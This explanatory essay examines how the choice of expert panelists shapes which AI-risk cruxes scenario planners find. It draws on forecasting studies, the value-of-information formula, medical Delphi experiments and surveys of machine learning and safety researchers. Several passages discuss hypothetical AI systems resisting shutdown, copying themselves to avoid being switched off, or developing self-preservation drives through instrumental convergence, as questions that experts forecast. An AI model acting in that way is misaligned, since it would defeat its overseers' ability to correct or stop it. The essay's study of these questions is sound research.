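# How the choice of experts shapes which AI cruxes are found

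## Cruxes, panels and scenario dimensions

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can forecast with much confidence. Planners write several contrasting accounts of how events might go, built around a few open questions whose answers would make the largest difference. For AI, they often ask a panel of experts to identify those questions. One competent panel should do about as well as another if the choice of questions depends mostly on the subject, but if it depends on who is on the panel, then selecting the panel partly determines the scenarios.

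A 2023 experiment gives some reason to worry that the choice of experts affects which cruxes are found. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Eleven "skeptics" thought this very unlikely, and eleven "concerned" participants thought it a serious prospect. Both groups considered the same list of shorter-term questions, nearly all of which would be answered by 2030, and gave forecasts showing how much each answer would change their view of the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found no overlap among the two groups' top questions, except that each group would change its mind if people who already agreed with it changed theirs. A planner who consulted only the skeptics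 would have written scenarios about lethal technologies and AI interference in elections, while one who consulted only the concerned group would have written about war between major powers and alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

The 2023 study doesn't show that each profession has its own questions, because its design can't separate opinion from profession. The organisers chose participants for their forecasts, and the two groups also differed in profession. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a verified record of accurate short-run forecasts. The other two, like the concerned group, were domain experts, whom organisers recruit for their knowledge of the subject and not for a forecasting record. The labels are also a little loose. Most superforecasters have the title from Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company,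 but *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) counted among its eight superforecasters one person who lacked the title and had a comparable record. Several of the concerned experts in the 2023 study also had strong public forecasting records.

### From a panel to a set of scenarios

A crux is an open question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question, with each possible answer weighted by its probability. The larger question is called the ultimate question. In the 2023 study, it was whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. A scenario dimension, or axis, is an uncertainty whose outcomes distinguish one scenario from another. Turning a panel's cruxes into a planner's dimensions takes several steps.

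Organisers begin with a sampling frame, the list or network from which they recruit. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited their skeptics from an earlier forecasting tournament, choosing participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had argued their case well. For the concerned group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely. Researchers outside AI recruit in similar ways. In *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study*, Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck (2020) describe how they sought panelists from ten kinds of stakeholder for a project on European door-to-door air travel in 2035. They searched their own contacts, conference lists and LinkedIn, and they concede that personal networks can bias a sample. Of the 18 experts they interviewed beforehand, 13 worked in Germany,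 probably because the researchers were German.

Somebody then has to propose the candidate questions. A panel's make-up can first affect the result here, since nobody can rate a question that is missing from the list. In the 2023 study, the participants and the research team produced about 250 ideas. The team picked 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and developed four for forecasts of about an hour. Schmalz and colleagues drew 51 draft statements about 2035 from a literature review and their interviews, and kept 17, partly to spare the panel a long questionnaire. Only six of the 18 interviewees joined that panel, so most of the people who shaped the questions did not rate them. In both projects the organisers did much of the cutting, an influence that a list of panelists doesn't show.

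Panelists then rate the statements or questions. In the air travel project, they scored each statement for probability, impact and desirability. In the 2023 study, they gave probabilities, which the researchers used to calculate how much each question mattered. Panelists bring different beliefs to this step, and sometimes they understand the question differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that holds out against powerful governments, while a doubter may picture an incident that only technically fits the wording. Their answers would then differ even if they would react identically to the same event.

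Many panels rate their questions using the Delphi format, an anonymous survey in several rounds that the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Between rounds, panelists see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own, so a panelist's final rating can depend on who else is taking part.

The organisers must then combine the individual ratings into a ranking. Rosenberg and colleagues took the median within each group and kept the groups separate. Combining all 22 people into one group, or taking the mean, could produce a different ranking from the same ratings.

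Finally, the planner builds scenarios from the top-ranked questions. Two questions with two outcomes each make four scenarios, and three make eight, so there is rarely room for more. A question that slips from second place to fourth can therefore drop out of the scenarios even if experts rate it only slightly lower. A ranking also does not show how the questions are related. If two cruxes nearly always come out the same way, two of the four scenarios are close to impossible, and the second crux adds little. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on several questions at once, so they could not tell how much their own leading cruxes overlapped.

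### Forecast levels and cruxes

A forecast level is the probability that a person gives to the ultimate question. Whether two people have similar forecast levels does not determine whether they have the same cruxes. In an invented example, four panelists consider whether, by 2030, evaluators will find an AI system that can evade shutdown, and whether two major powers will go to war. To keep the arithmetic simple, each panelist gives both questions a 50% chance of a yes.

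| Panelist | Forecast of catastrophe now | Forecast after evasion: yes / no | Forecast after war: yes / no | Crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 10% | 18% / 2% | 10% / 10% | Evasion |
| Omar | 10% | 10% / 10% | 18% / 2% | War |
| Petra | 2% | 3.6% / 0.4% | 2% / 2% | Evasion |
| Sam | 40% | 60% / 20% | 40% / 40% | Evasion |

In a survey that asked only for the probability of catastrophe, Nora and Omar would appear to agree. But they have no crux in common, and a planner would draw a different axis after talking to each of them. Petra's and Sam's forecasts differ by a factor of twenty, yet both would lead the planner to the same axis. A gap or match between two professions' forecasts, however well established, therefore does not show whether they would choose the same scenario dimensions. Showing that requires the conditional forecasts in the middle columns, or equivalent information.

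### Measuring a crux

The 2023 study ranked its questions by value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects to change their forecast on the ultimate question after learning a crux's answer. The formula is

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

U is a yes on the ultimate question, and C is a yes on the crux. P(U) and P(C) are the probabilities the person currently gives to each, and P(not C) = 1 − P(C). P(U|C) is the forecast they would give for U if they learned that C had happened, and P(U|not C) is their forecast if they learned it had not.

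KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no question with an old probability p and a new probability q it is

KL(q ‖ p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

with logarithms to base 10. The divergence is zero if the forecast stays where it was, and it grows as the new forecast moves away from the old one. It also has a meaning in terms of accuracy. Forecasters can earn a log score, the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever in fact happened, and the divergence is the improvement in that score that a person expects from replacing p with q, if q is right. The formula takes this improvement for a yes and for a no, and weights each by its probability. Appendix 2 of the study describes the calculation in the same way. The logarithm is there because many of the participants worked with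 very small numbers, and the researchers thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with an imaginary forecaster, Alice. She puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her forecast of catastrophe will rise to 28%. Her forecast if it doesn't, P(U|not C), must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157, or 15.7%, because the average of her two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her present one. The researchers also inferred participants' P(U|not C) and asked them directly only for the other probabilities.

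If the answer is yes, the divergence of 28% from 20% is 0.00797. If it is no, the divergence of 15.7% from 20% is 0.00267. Alice's VOI is therefore 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045, which matches the study's figure. Natural logarithms would make every VOI about 2.3 times as large.

The VOI of 0.0045 is easier to interpret when compared with the value of the most informative thing Alice could learn, which is whether the catastrophe happens. For her, that is worth 0.20 × log(1/0.20) + 0.80 × log(1/0.80) = 0.217. McCaslin and colleagues identify this quantity as the entropy of U, the standard measure of how uncertain she is to begin with. A crux's percent of maximum is its VOI divided by this maximum. For Alice's question it is 2.08%, whatever the base of the logarithm. The concerned group's highest-ranked questions scored at about that level.

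The ceiling on VOI matters a good deal when panelists' starting forecasts are far apart. It is about 0.24 at a forecast of 25% and about 0.0034 at 0.1%, roughly seventy times lower. People who are almost sure of something cannot coherently expect their forecast to change much. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can give at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%. Among the four invented panelists, Sam's VOI for the evasion question is more than eleven times Petra's (0.0375 against 0.0033), but as percentages of each person's maximum they are fairly close, at 12.8% and 7.6%. Averaging raw VOI over a mixed panel would therefore mostly reproduce the views of its more worried members.

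Some dramatic events have a low VOI because it counts probability as well as effect. If Alice also gives a 1% chance to a disaster that would triple her forecast to 60%, the VOI of that disaster is about 0.0017, just over a third of that of the self-copying question. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags" and list them separately from cruxes, noting that some people use "crux" for both. A planner who cares most about early warning might reasonably prefer the red flags.

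In decision analysis, VOI usually means something else. *Value of Information*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines it by how far answering a question lets a decision-maker improve a decision. Resolving a crux with high VOI in the 2023 sense might not change any decision. In both senses, VOI depends on the person. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) points out that the expected value of information depends on the prior distribution, which is what someone believes before the new information arrives. The same question can thus be worth a lot to one panelist and nothing to another without either having made a mistake.

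Planners can also mistake a crux for a cause. Most participants in the 2023 study seem to have treated a crux as evidence about the state of the world in 2030, not as something that would change it. Someone might raise their forecast of the risk on hearing that the United States had passed strict AI rules, even if they thought the rules reduced it, because they also thought only alarming developments could have got the rules passed. Planners who treat such a crux as a driving force, and build a scenario in which regulation causes the harm, have misread the forecast.

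### Convergent and divergent cruxes

VOI is calculated for one person at a time. To study disputes, Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much the answer to a crux is expected to narrow or widen the disagreement between two people. They measured how much the pair disagreed at present, and how much they would disagree if the answer were yes and if it were no. They then averaged the last two figures, weighting them by a compromise between the pair's probabilities for the crux. VOD is the present disagreement minus that average. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive, meaning the two people are expected to end up closer together, and divergent if its VOD is negative.

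Their example involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. One person is 99% sure that AGI will come and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60%. The other puts both chances at 1%. If AGI arrived, both would put the chance of catastrophe at 60%. If it did not, the first would stay at 60% and the second would drop to 0.4%. On the logarithmic scale, their disagreement is now about 1.28, and it would fall to zero with AGI and rise to about 1.5 without it. Their odds on AGI are 99 to 1 for and 99 to 1 against, so the compromise (the geometric mean of the odds) is an even chance. The expected disagreement is then a little under 0.77, and the VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of the initial disagreement.

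Nora and Omar are in the opposite position. They both start at 10%, but once the evasion question is answered, Nora will move to 18% or 2% and Omar will stay at 10%. The evasion question is therefore a divergent crux for them, with a VOD of about −0.04, and so is the question about war.

Petra and Sam are a less obvious case because they share a crux, and a yes would worry both of them more and a no would worry both less. A yes would put Petra at 3.6% and Sam at 60%, and a no would put them at 0.4% and 20%. The expected gap is 38 percentage points, the same as today. On the logarithmic scale it grows slightly, from 0.58 to 0.63, so by this measure their shared crux is divergent.

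## What Delphi experiments show about choosing a panel

Most direct comparisons of panels come from medicine, where groups of doctors rate treatments for clinical guidelines, and a few come from business foresight. Researchers either gave different groups the same questionnaire or split one group's answers by profession. Delphi panels are common, but according to *The COMET Handbook*, a manual for choosing which outcomes clinical trials should measure, researchers have seldom investigated how panel composition affects a Delphi.

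### How organisers pick a panel

Organisers who want recognised authorities often search a literature, list the authors with the most papers or citations, and invite people from the top of the list. Other researchers can repeat this procedure, but it misses newcomers and people whose work rarely leads to papers, such as company engineers and civil servants. It also limits the panel to authors in the literature the organisers thought to search.

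Peer nomination can reach some of those people. Organisers ask a few well-informed contacts for names, and may then ask the nominees for more. People mostly name those they know and respect, so the search may miss a school of thought that the first contacts don't follow. In the 2023 AI study, the search for concerned experts began with peer nominations.

Quotas by role prevent one profession from filling the panel, but organisers set quotas only for the roles they think of. Schmalz and colleagues defined ten stakeholder groups for their study of passenger air travel, all from the mobility industry, so their quotas reserved no places for passengers. A quota also doesn't ensure that the people who fill it are typical of their group. For *The impact of panel composition and topic on stakeholder perspectives*, Khodyakov, Park and colleagues (2022) used their own networks and social media to recruit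 90 maternal and child health professionals and 90 women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Neither group of recruits was very typical. Of the professionals in the analysis, 77% were researchers and only 19% mainly provided care. Of the women who stated their education, 61% had a master's or doctoral degree.

Some organisers ask respondents to rate their own expertise and drop those who score themselves low. This takes little effort, but it partly selects for confidence. A specialist who knows how much remains unsettled may claim less expertise than an enthusiast. A minimum number of years in the field is easier to verify. Khodyakov and colleagues required their professionals to have at least five years, and Schmalz and colleagues required two. In a young field, a five-year rule could exclude many of the people working in it.

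Inviting a random sample from a register avoids most of these problems, but refusals bring some of them back. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, sampled from a national database of 27,723 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in England and from lists of 720 mental health professionals. Only 5.8% of the GPs and 15.5% of the mental health professionals invited to the in-person groups took part. The participating GPs resembled GPs nationally in age and sex, but the researchers accept that they may have differed in other ways. Interest in the subject is one likely difference. The review *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators* even recommends willingness to participate as a selection criterion, because it keeps people from dropping out.

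### Specialists rating their own procedures

The best-supported finding in the medical literature is that doctors who perform a procedure rate it more favourably than doctors who don't. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, examined 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared groups with one another. They found this effect, and also that people were more critical of performance criteria that applied to them. They found no clear pattern by country, and little general evidence that any personal characteristic except specialty mattered.

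*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) compares the ratings of three vascular surgeons and six other physicians who served together on a RAND panel about surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. The panel rated how appropriate surgery was for 782 indications, or types of case in which a doctor might consider operating. The surgeons' ratings averaged 5.1 and the other physicians' 4.5. On 221 indications that the panel also rated for necessity, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8.

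Weighting the appropriateness averages by the number of members gives 4.7 for the whole panel. If six of the nine had been surgeons with similar views, it would have been 4.9. Even a small change in ratings can matter, because RAND panels turn ratings into categories. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes the usual rule for a scale from 1 to 9: a procedure is appropriate if the median rating is 7 or more and uncertain if the median is between 4 and 6, provided that the panelists don't disagree too widely. Suppose three surgeons give ratings of 7, 8 and 8, and six other physicians give 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6. The median is 6, so the operation is uncertain. If surgeons who give 7 and 8 replace two of the other physicians, who gave 5 and 6, the mean rises only from 6.1 to 6.6, but the median rises to 7 and the operation becomes appropriate. Similarly, if a planner keeps only the top two or three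 cruxes, a small change in the panel can change which ones are kept.

Herrin and colleagues also compared the ratings with guidelines from two professional societies of vascular surgeons. The surgeons on the panel agreed with the guidelines more than the other physicians did, and the researchers concluded that this explained why the RAND panel's results differed so much from the societies' recommendations. The panel's summary ratings alone would not have shown this disagreement between surgeons and other physicians.

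Still, three surgeons on one panel are weak evidence of what surgeons in general think. Coulter, Adams and Shekelle (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, compared two panels that RAND convened in 1990 and 1991 on spinal manipulation for low back pain. One had medical and chiropractic members, and the other had only chiropractors. With one panel of each kind, however, the effect of profession is hard to separate from the effect of the individuals chosen. It helps to know how much panels of the same make-up would differ. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, could measure this because they had three nine-member multidisciplinary panels rate the same two procedures in parallel.

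The ratings also don't show why specialists favour their own procedures. A surgeon might overrate an operation because it provides her income, or she might know better than a general physician which patients benefit. Similarly, either self-interest or better knowledge could explain why the concerned experts in the 2023 AI study ranked alignment research among their top cruxes.

### When a mixed panel makes little difference

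Carpenter and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 263 GPs and 83 mental health professionals in 20 groups. Half the groups had only GPs and half had both professions. They rated treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain in 64 short clinical scenarios, using a scale from 1 to 9. The four treatments were cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy, brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants. Sixteen groups met for a discussion before rating the scenarios again, so strictly speaking they were not Delphi panels. The other four worked by mail.

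Profession had the largest effect of any personal characteristic. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, and behavioural therapy 0.6 points lower. GPs rated both brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. Differences by age and sex were smaller, and the researchers thought they were unlikely to matter except at the margin.

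Yet mixed and GP-only groups did not differ significantly overall in their ratings. Carpenter and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPs gave similar ratings in either kind of group. Differences between individuals offer another explanation. If the variation the model leaves unexplained is normally distributed, two members of the same profession would typically differ by about two points on a given scenario, more than the 1.2-point average gap between the professions on cognitive behavioural therapy. Much of this variation cancels out in a group, but the mean ratings of two groups of eleven from the same profession would still differ by about 0.6 points on a typical scenario. The mixed groups that met in person had about five mental health professionals out of eleven, enough to move the mean for cognitive behavioural therapy by a little under 0.6 points. For a single scenario, then,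 mixing the professions would change the mean rating about as much as drawing a new group of GPs.

GPs were less favourable to two treatments and slightly more favourable to the other two, so the differences between professions also partly offset one another in the overall effect, which averages across treatments. That average can be close to zero even if the professions would rank the treatments differently.

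Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005), in *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, used the sixteen groups that met to test whether mixed groups disagreed more among themselves. They measured the average distance of members' ratings from their group's median and found no significant effect of composition. They considered the method robust in this respect. The result is fairly strong evidence that adding a second profession need not make a panel more divided, although two equally divided groups can still reach different ratings.

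Whether a panel's composition appears to affect its judgments can also depend on how researchers group the panelists. *Indicators for evaluating European population health* used a Delphi panel that included scientific experts and stakeholders, and the two groups did not differ in how relevant they thought the indicators were. When the researchers grouped the same panelists by professional background, they found significant differences on indicators of the economic and social environment, the physical environment and health outcomes.

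### Revision in mixed and homogeneous panels

A panel's make-up can affect the results again when its members revise their ratings between rounds. Khodyakov and colleagues tested this by random assignment, with 60 professionals on one panel, 60 patients on another, and 30 of each on a mixed panel. Participants rated the seriousness of 11 health outcomes linked to weight gain in pregnancy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then saw their panel's ratings and spent two weeks in an anonymous online discussion, in which each person was labeled only as a professional or a patient. After that, they could revise their ratings. The analysis covers 143 people and 1,491 pairs of ratings.

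| Group | Ratings changed | Ratings changed by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Patients, patients-only panel | 50% | 34% |
| Patients, mixed panel | 59% | 41% |
| Professionals, professionals-only panel | 58% | 42% |
| Professionals, mixed panel | 53% | 34% |

Patients revised their answers more when professionals were on the panel with them, while professionals revised more when the panel had no patients. Khodyakov and colleagues suggest that patients may have been eager to learn from people with specialised knowledge. For the professionals, they mention "selective paternalism", clinicians' habit of discounting the patient's perspective when they believe they know best.

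These explanations may be right, but the evidence for the pattern they explain is weak. In the statistical model, the odds that patients on the mixed panel would change a rating were 1.5 times those of patients on the patients-only panel, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 2.3, which includes 1 and is therefore compatible with no difference. The evidence for professionals is weaker still, because the model compares both groups of professionals with the patients-only panel and not with each other. Khodyakov and colleagues present the results as hypotheses for later studies to test, which seems right.

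The results were clearer for less serious outcomes. On the least serious, such as an unplanned caesarean, the odds of a change were 2.7 times as high for patients on the mixed panel (interval 1.2 to 6.1), and on outcomes of medium seriousness they were 2.1 times as high (1.2 to 3.9). On the most serious, which included stillbirth and infant death, they were 0.7 times as high (0.4 to 1.2). Khodyakov and colleagues suggest that people revise more where several views are reasonable. Few people need a discussion to decide that infant death is serious, but most candidate cruxes about AI seem to allow several reasonable views.

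A panel could change half its ratings and end up with the same ranking, so a planner needs to know the direction of revisions as well as how often people make them. Carpenter and colleagues found that people's second ratings moved toward the group's median by about 0.3 points for every point between their first rating and the median. Someone who began at 8 would therefore come down by about 0.6 points in a group with a median of 6, and by about 0.9 in a group with a median of 5. Part of this movement may have nothing to do with the group, because a person who happens to give an unusually high rating once will tend to give a more ordinary one the next time.

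The professions remained divided despite the movement towards the median. That movement alone would have narrowed their 1.2-point gap on cognitive behavioural therapy by nearly 0.4 points, but mental health professionals also shifted slightly further in favour of the therapy than GPs did, leaving a gap of about one point. In most earlier medical studies, including the comparison by Coulter and colleagues, differences between doctors who provided a treatment and other clinicians also stayed about the same or narrowed. Carpenter and colleagues cite an exception, in which a mixed group and a group of surgeons moved further apart.

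### Company insiders, outsiders and personal values

Foresight panels are closer to AI scenario work because they rate possible futures rather than treatments. Förster and von der Gracht (2014), in *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight*, compared panelists from inside a company with panelists from outside and found several significant differences in their evaluations. They concluded that decision makers should consult the two kinds of panel differently, depending on the strategic purpose. In AI, the corresponding groups would be staff at AI companies and outside researchers. But significant differences in ratings don't establish that insiders and outsiders would have picked different statements as the most important.

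Organisers use profession and employer for quotas partly because they are easy to record. Spickermann, Zimmermann and von der Gracht (2014), in *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*, also considered less visible characteristics, especially people's values. They ran a Delphi on the future of multimodal mobility (journeys that combine several kinds of transport) and studied extreme response style, the tendency to choose the ends of a rating scale. Values significantly affected this tendency. Expertise mattered mainly in combination with other characteristics, and the effect of environmental values varied with age.

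Two panels with the same mix of professions could still differ in their members' values, and so in how many extreme answers they give. Extreme answers shift a mean more than a median, so their effect on the result depends partly on how the organisers pool the ratings. The study suggests that organisers should record more about panelists than their jobs, though it doesn't show that values change which questions people consider important.

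### Applying the results to AI cruxes

Medical ratings often differ between professions in their overall level, as two groups' forecasts of catastrophe can. Surgeons could have rated every indication 0.6 points higher than the other physicians and still put all 782 in the same order. For AI cruxes, the order is what matters, so Carpenter and colleagues' results are more informative because they compare the professions treatment by treatment. Relative to antidepressants, mental health professionals rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.5 points higher than GPs did. If GPs had preferred antidepressants by half a point, mental health professionals would have preferred the therapy by a full point. Profession can therefore change a ranking even when it has almost no effect on the average rating.

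A change in how panelists rank questions doesn't necessarily mean the cruxes have changed, because VOI depends on conditional probabilities, which a scale from 1 to 9 doesn't capture. Panelists could agree that a question is important but expect its answer to move their forecasts by very different amounts. There is also less research on questions that ask for probabilities. *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, which draws on three sets of expert estimates from the United States and Europe, says little is known about how the design of an expert elicitation affects the probability estimates it produces.

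A larger gap is that neither experiment tested whether a different panel would have written a different list of questions. Khodyakov and colleagues gave their panels 11 outcomes, and Carpenter and colleagues gave theirs 64 scenarios. In medicine this may do limited harm, because researchers can come close to listing every relevant case. Halm, Chassin and colleagues used the literature to draw up 1,557 mutually exclusive indications for carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, before a panel rated any of them (*Revisiting the appropriateness of carotid endarterectomy*). Nobody can list the open questions about AI in that way. Even for medical panels, Murphy, Black and colleagues advise organisers to consult the group's own clinicians as well as the literature when choosing which details to include in scenarios (*Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical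 guideline development*). If professions differ mainly in which questions occur to them, experiments with fixed lists will underestimate the effect of the panel.

That possibility is a good reason to mix professions when people are proposing questions. Hutchings and Raine prefer groups with several specialties because they can consider a wider range of opinions. A wider range helps organisers avoid missing a crux. The case for pooling everyone's ratings afterwards is weaker. *The COMET Handbook* describes how some researchers combine all stakeholders into one panel regardless of group, while others run a separate panel for each group. Organisers who record ratings by group can combine them later, but they can't recover the groups from a combined median.

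Medical research offers some means of checking whether mixed panels are also more accurate. In the 1980s, doctors argued over carotid endarterectomy without proof that it worked, but by the time Halm and colleagues convened their panel, randomised trials had tested it. The English groups of GPs and mental health professionals also rated treatments that had already been studied, and their ratings matched the research in about half of the scenarios. The GP-only groups' ratings were more likely to match it than the mixed groups' ratings.

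Panels on long-run AI have no comparable check yet. After 2030, the organisers of the 2023 study can score the panelists' forecasts on the shorter-term questions and check whether the panelists changed their minds as much as they had expected. A panelist could do well on both measures and still have chosen a poor crux, if the answer to that question turns out to have little bearing on whether a catastrophe happens by 2100.

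## Surveys of machine learning researchers and safety researchers

Machine learning researchers build the systems that a panel on AI would discuss, and safety researchers study how those systems could go wrong. Some people do both, but an organiser can easily fill a panel from one group and hardly hear from the other. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put the same nine statements to both, much as the medical researchers gave one set of cases to surgeons and other physicians. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.)

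Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of them had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Academics made up 66.3% of the respondents, industry staff 16.3% and safety researchers 9.3%.

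### Where the groups differ

Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The table gives each group's average for five of the nine statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
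| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

On each of the first four statements, the safety researchers' average is more than a point away from the averages of both other groups. Academics and industry staff are never more than 0.3 points apart. If these respondents are typical, replacing a professor with a company engineer would barely change a panel's average opinions, while replacing either with a safety researcher would change them a good deal.

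However, the safety column is based on very few people. The career percentages don't fit a total of 111, but they do fit 86, made up of 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. The safety averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so apparently only seven of the eight rated the statements. Their average for the statement that we can always turn AIs off was 1.29, which means the seven ratings add up to nine. At least five of the seven must therefore have strongly disagreed, and none can have agreed.

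Gaps this large would be unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample of safety researchers, even one of only seven. But most of Field's seven came from one fellowship. These fellows chose the same programme and may well have read the same papers, so they could be more alike than seven safety researchers from different companies and universities.

The near-agreement on self-preservation is also uncertain. The margin of error on the gap between safety researchers and academics is about 0.8 points either way, so the real difference could be a full point. Going by the averages alone, the groups seem to disagree less about whether advanced AI would try to protect itself than about whether people could stop it.

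Other surveys have found similar doubts about existing methods. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Opinion may have shifted since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 published researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The poll is small, and its definition of AGI is less demanding than Field's.

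Field hoped to find the cruxes of the debate by identifying the statements experts disagree on. Those statements are good candidates, but the survey can't show which of the nine are cruxes, because Field did not ask how respondents' views of the risk would change if a statement proved true or false.

### Two clusters of belief

Field found that people who agreed with one sceptical statement tended to agree with others, and used these correlations to describe two views of AI. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" expect future systems to have no goals of their own, think warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and trust that people could switch the systems off. They also tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control without anyone designing them, and believe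 technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers are more likely to hold this view.

An organiser who selects panelists for one of these traits will therefore tend to get the others too. For example, requiring panelists to know the alignment literature would probably also bring in people who doubt that an off switch would work, even though the rule sounds neutral.

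The clusters are fairly loose. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both, although the statements belong to opposite clusters. The correlations don't establish that there are two camps, because they would also appear if experts were spread evenly along a scale from one view to the other.

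### Concepts that panelists don't know

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from safety research.

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI that becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
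| Instrumental convergence | Agents with different goals tend to share certain sub-goals | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because many arguments about loss of control depend on it. An AI system that books flights and one that proves theorems have different goals, but neither can achieve its goal once switched off. If they plan well enough, both have a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave them that aim.

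The abstract of Field's paper mistakenly states that only 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The 21% are those who knew the concept well or a fair amount. About another 16% knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it, plus an unreported share of the remaining 63% who had heard the term but knew nothing more. Among academics, 70% had never heard of the concept or had only heard the term.

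A panelist who doesn't know about instrumental convergence can easily miss a crux that depends on it. Suppose a candidate question is whether, by 2030, AI systems trained for office work will resist being replaced without being trained to. Someone who knows the concept can take a yes as evidence about advanced systems in general, because instrumental convergence implies such behaviour for almost any goal. Someone who doesn't may regard the same incident as a fault in one product. Their forecast of catastrophe would then be the same whether the answer was yes or no, so the question would have a VOI of zero for them and they would have no reason to propose it.

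But people can have an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, so at least 14% agreed while knowing little or nothing about instrumental convergence. Similarly, 43% of respondents had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", the standard practice of fitting a model by minimising its average error on the training data, though many of them have probably done it. Even so, agreeing with a statement about self-preservation is easier than thinking of the idea unprompted.

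The choice of term also affects the result. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked machine learning authors how familiar they were with "AI safety", described broadly as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operator's intentions. On average, respondents reported moderate familiarity. Familiarity with Field's more specialised terms requires more knowledge of the subject.

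Only one person also needs to suggest a question for it to join the list of candidates. If 30% of academics know at least a little about instrumental convergence, the chance that nobody on a random panel of ten does is 0.7^10, or about 3%. On a panel of five, it is 17%. Unfamiliarity is therefore more likely to cause problems later, when organisers cut the list and panelists rate what remains.

### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

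Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. The contrast looks stronger on whether we can always turn AI off. Of those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the others.

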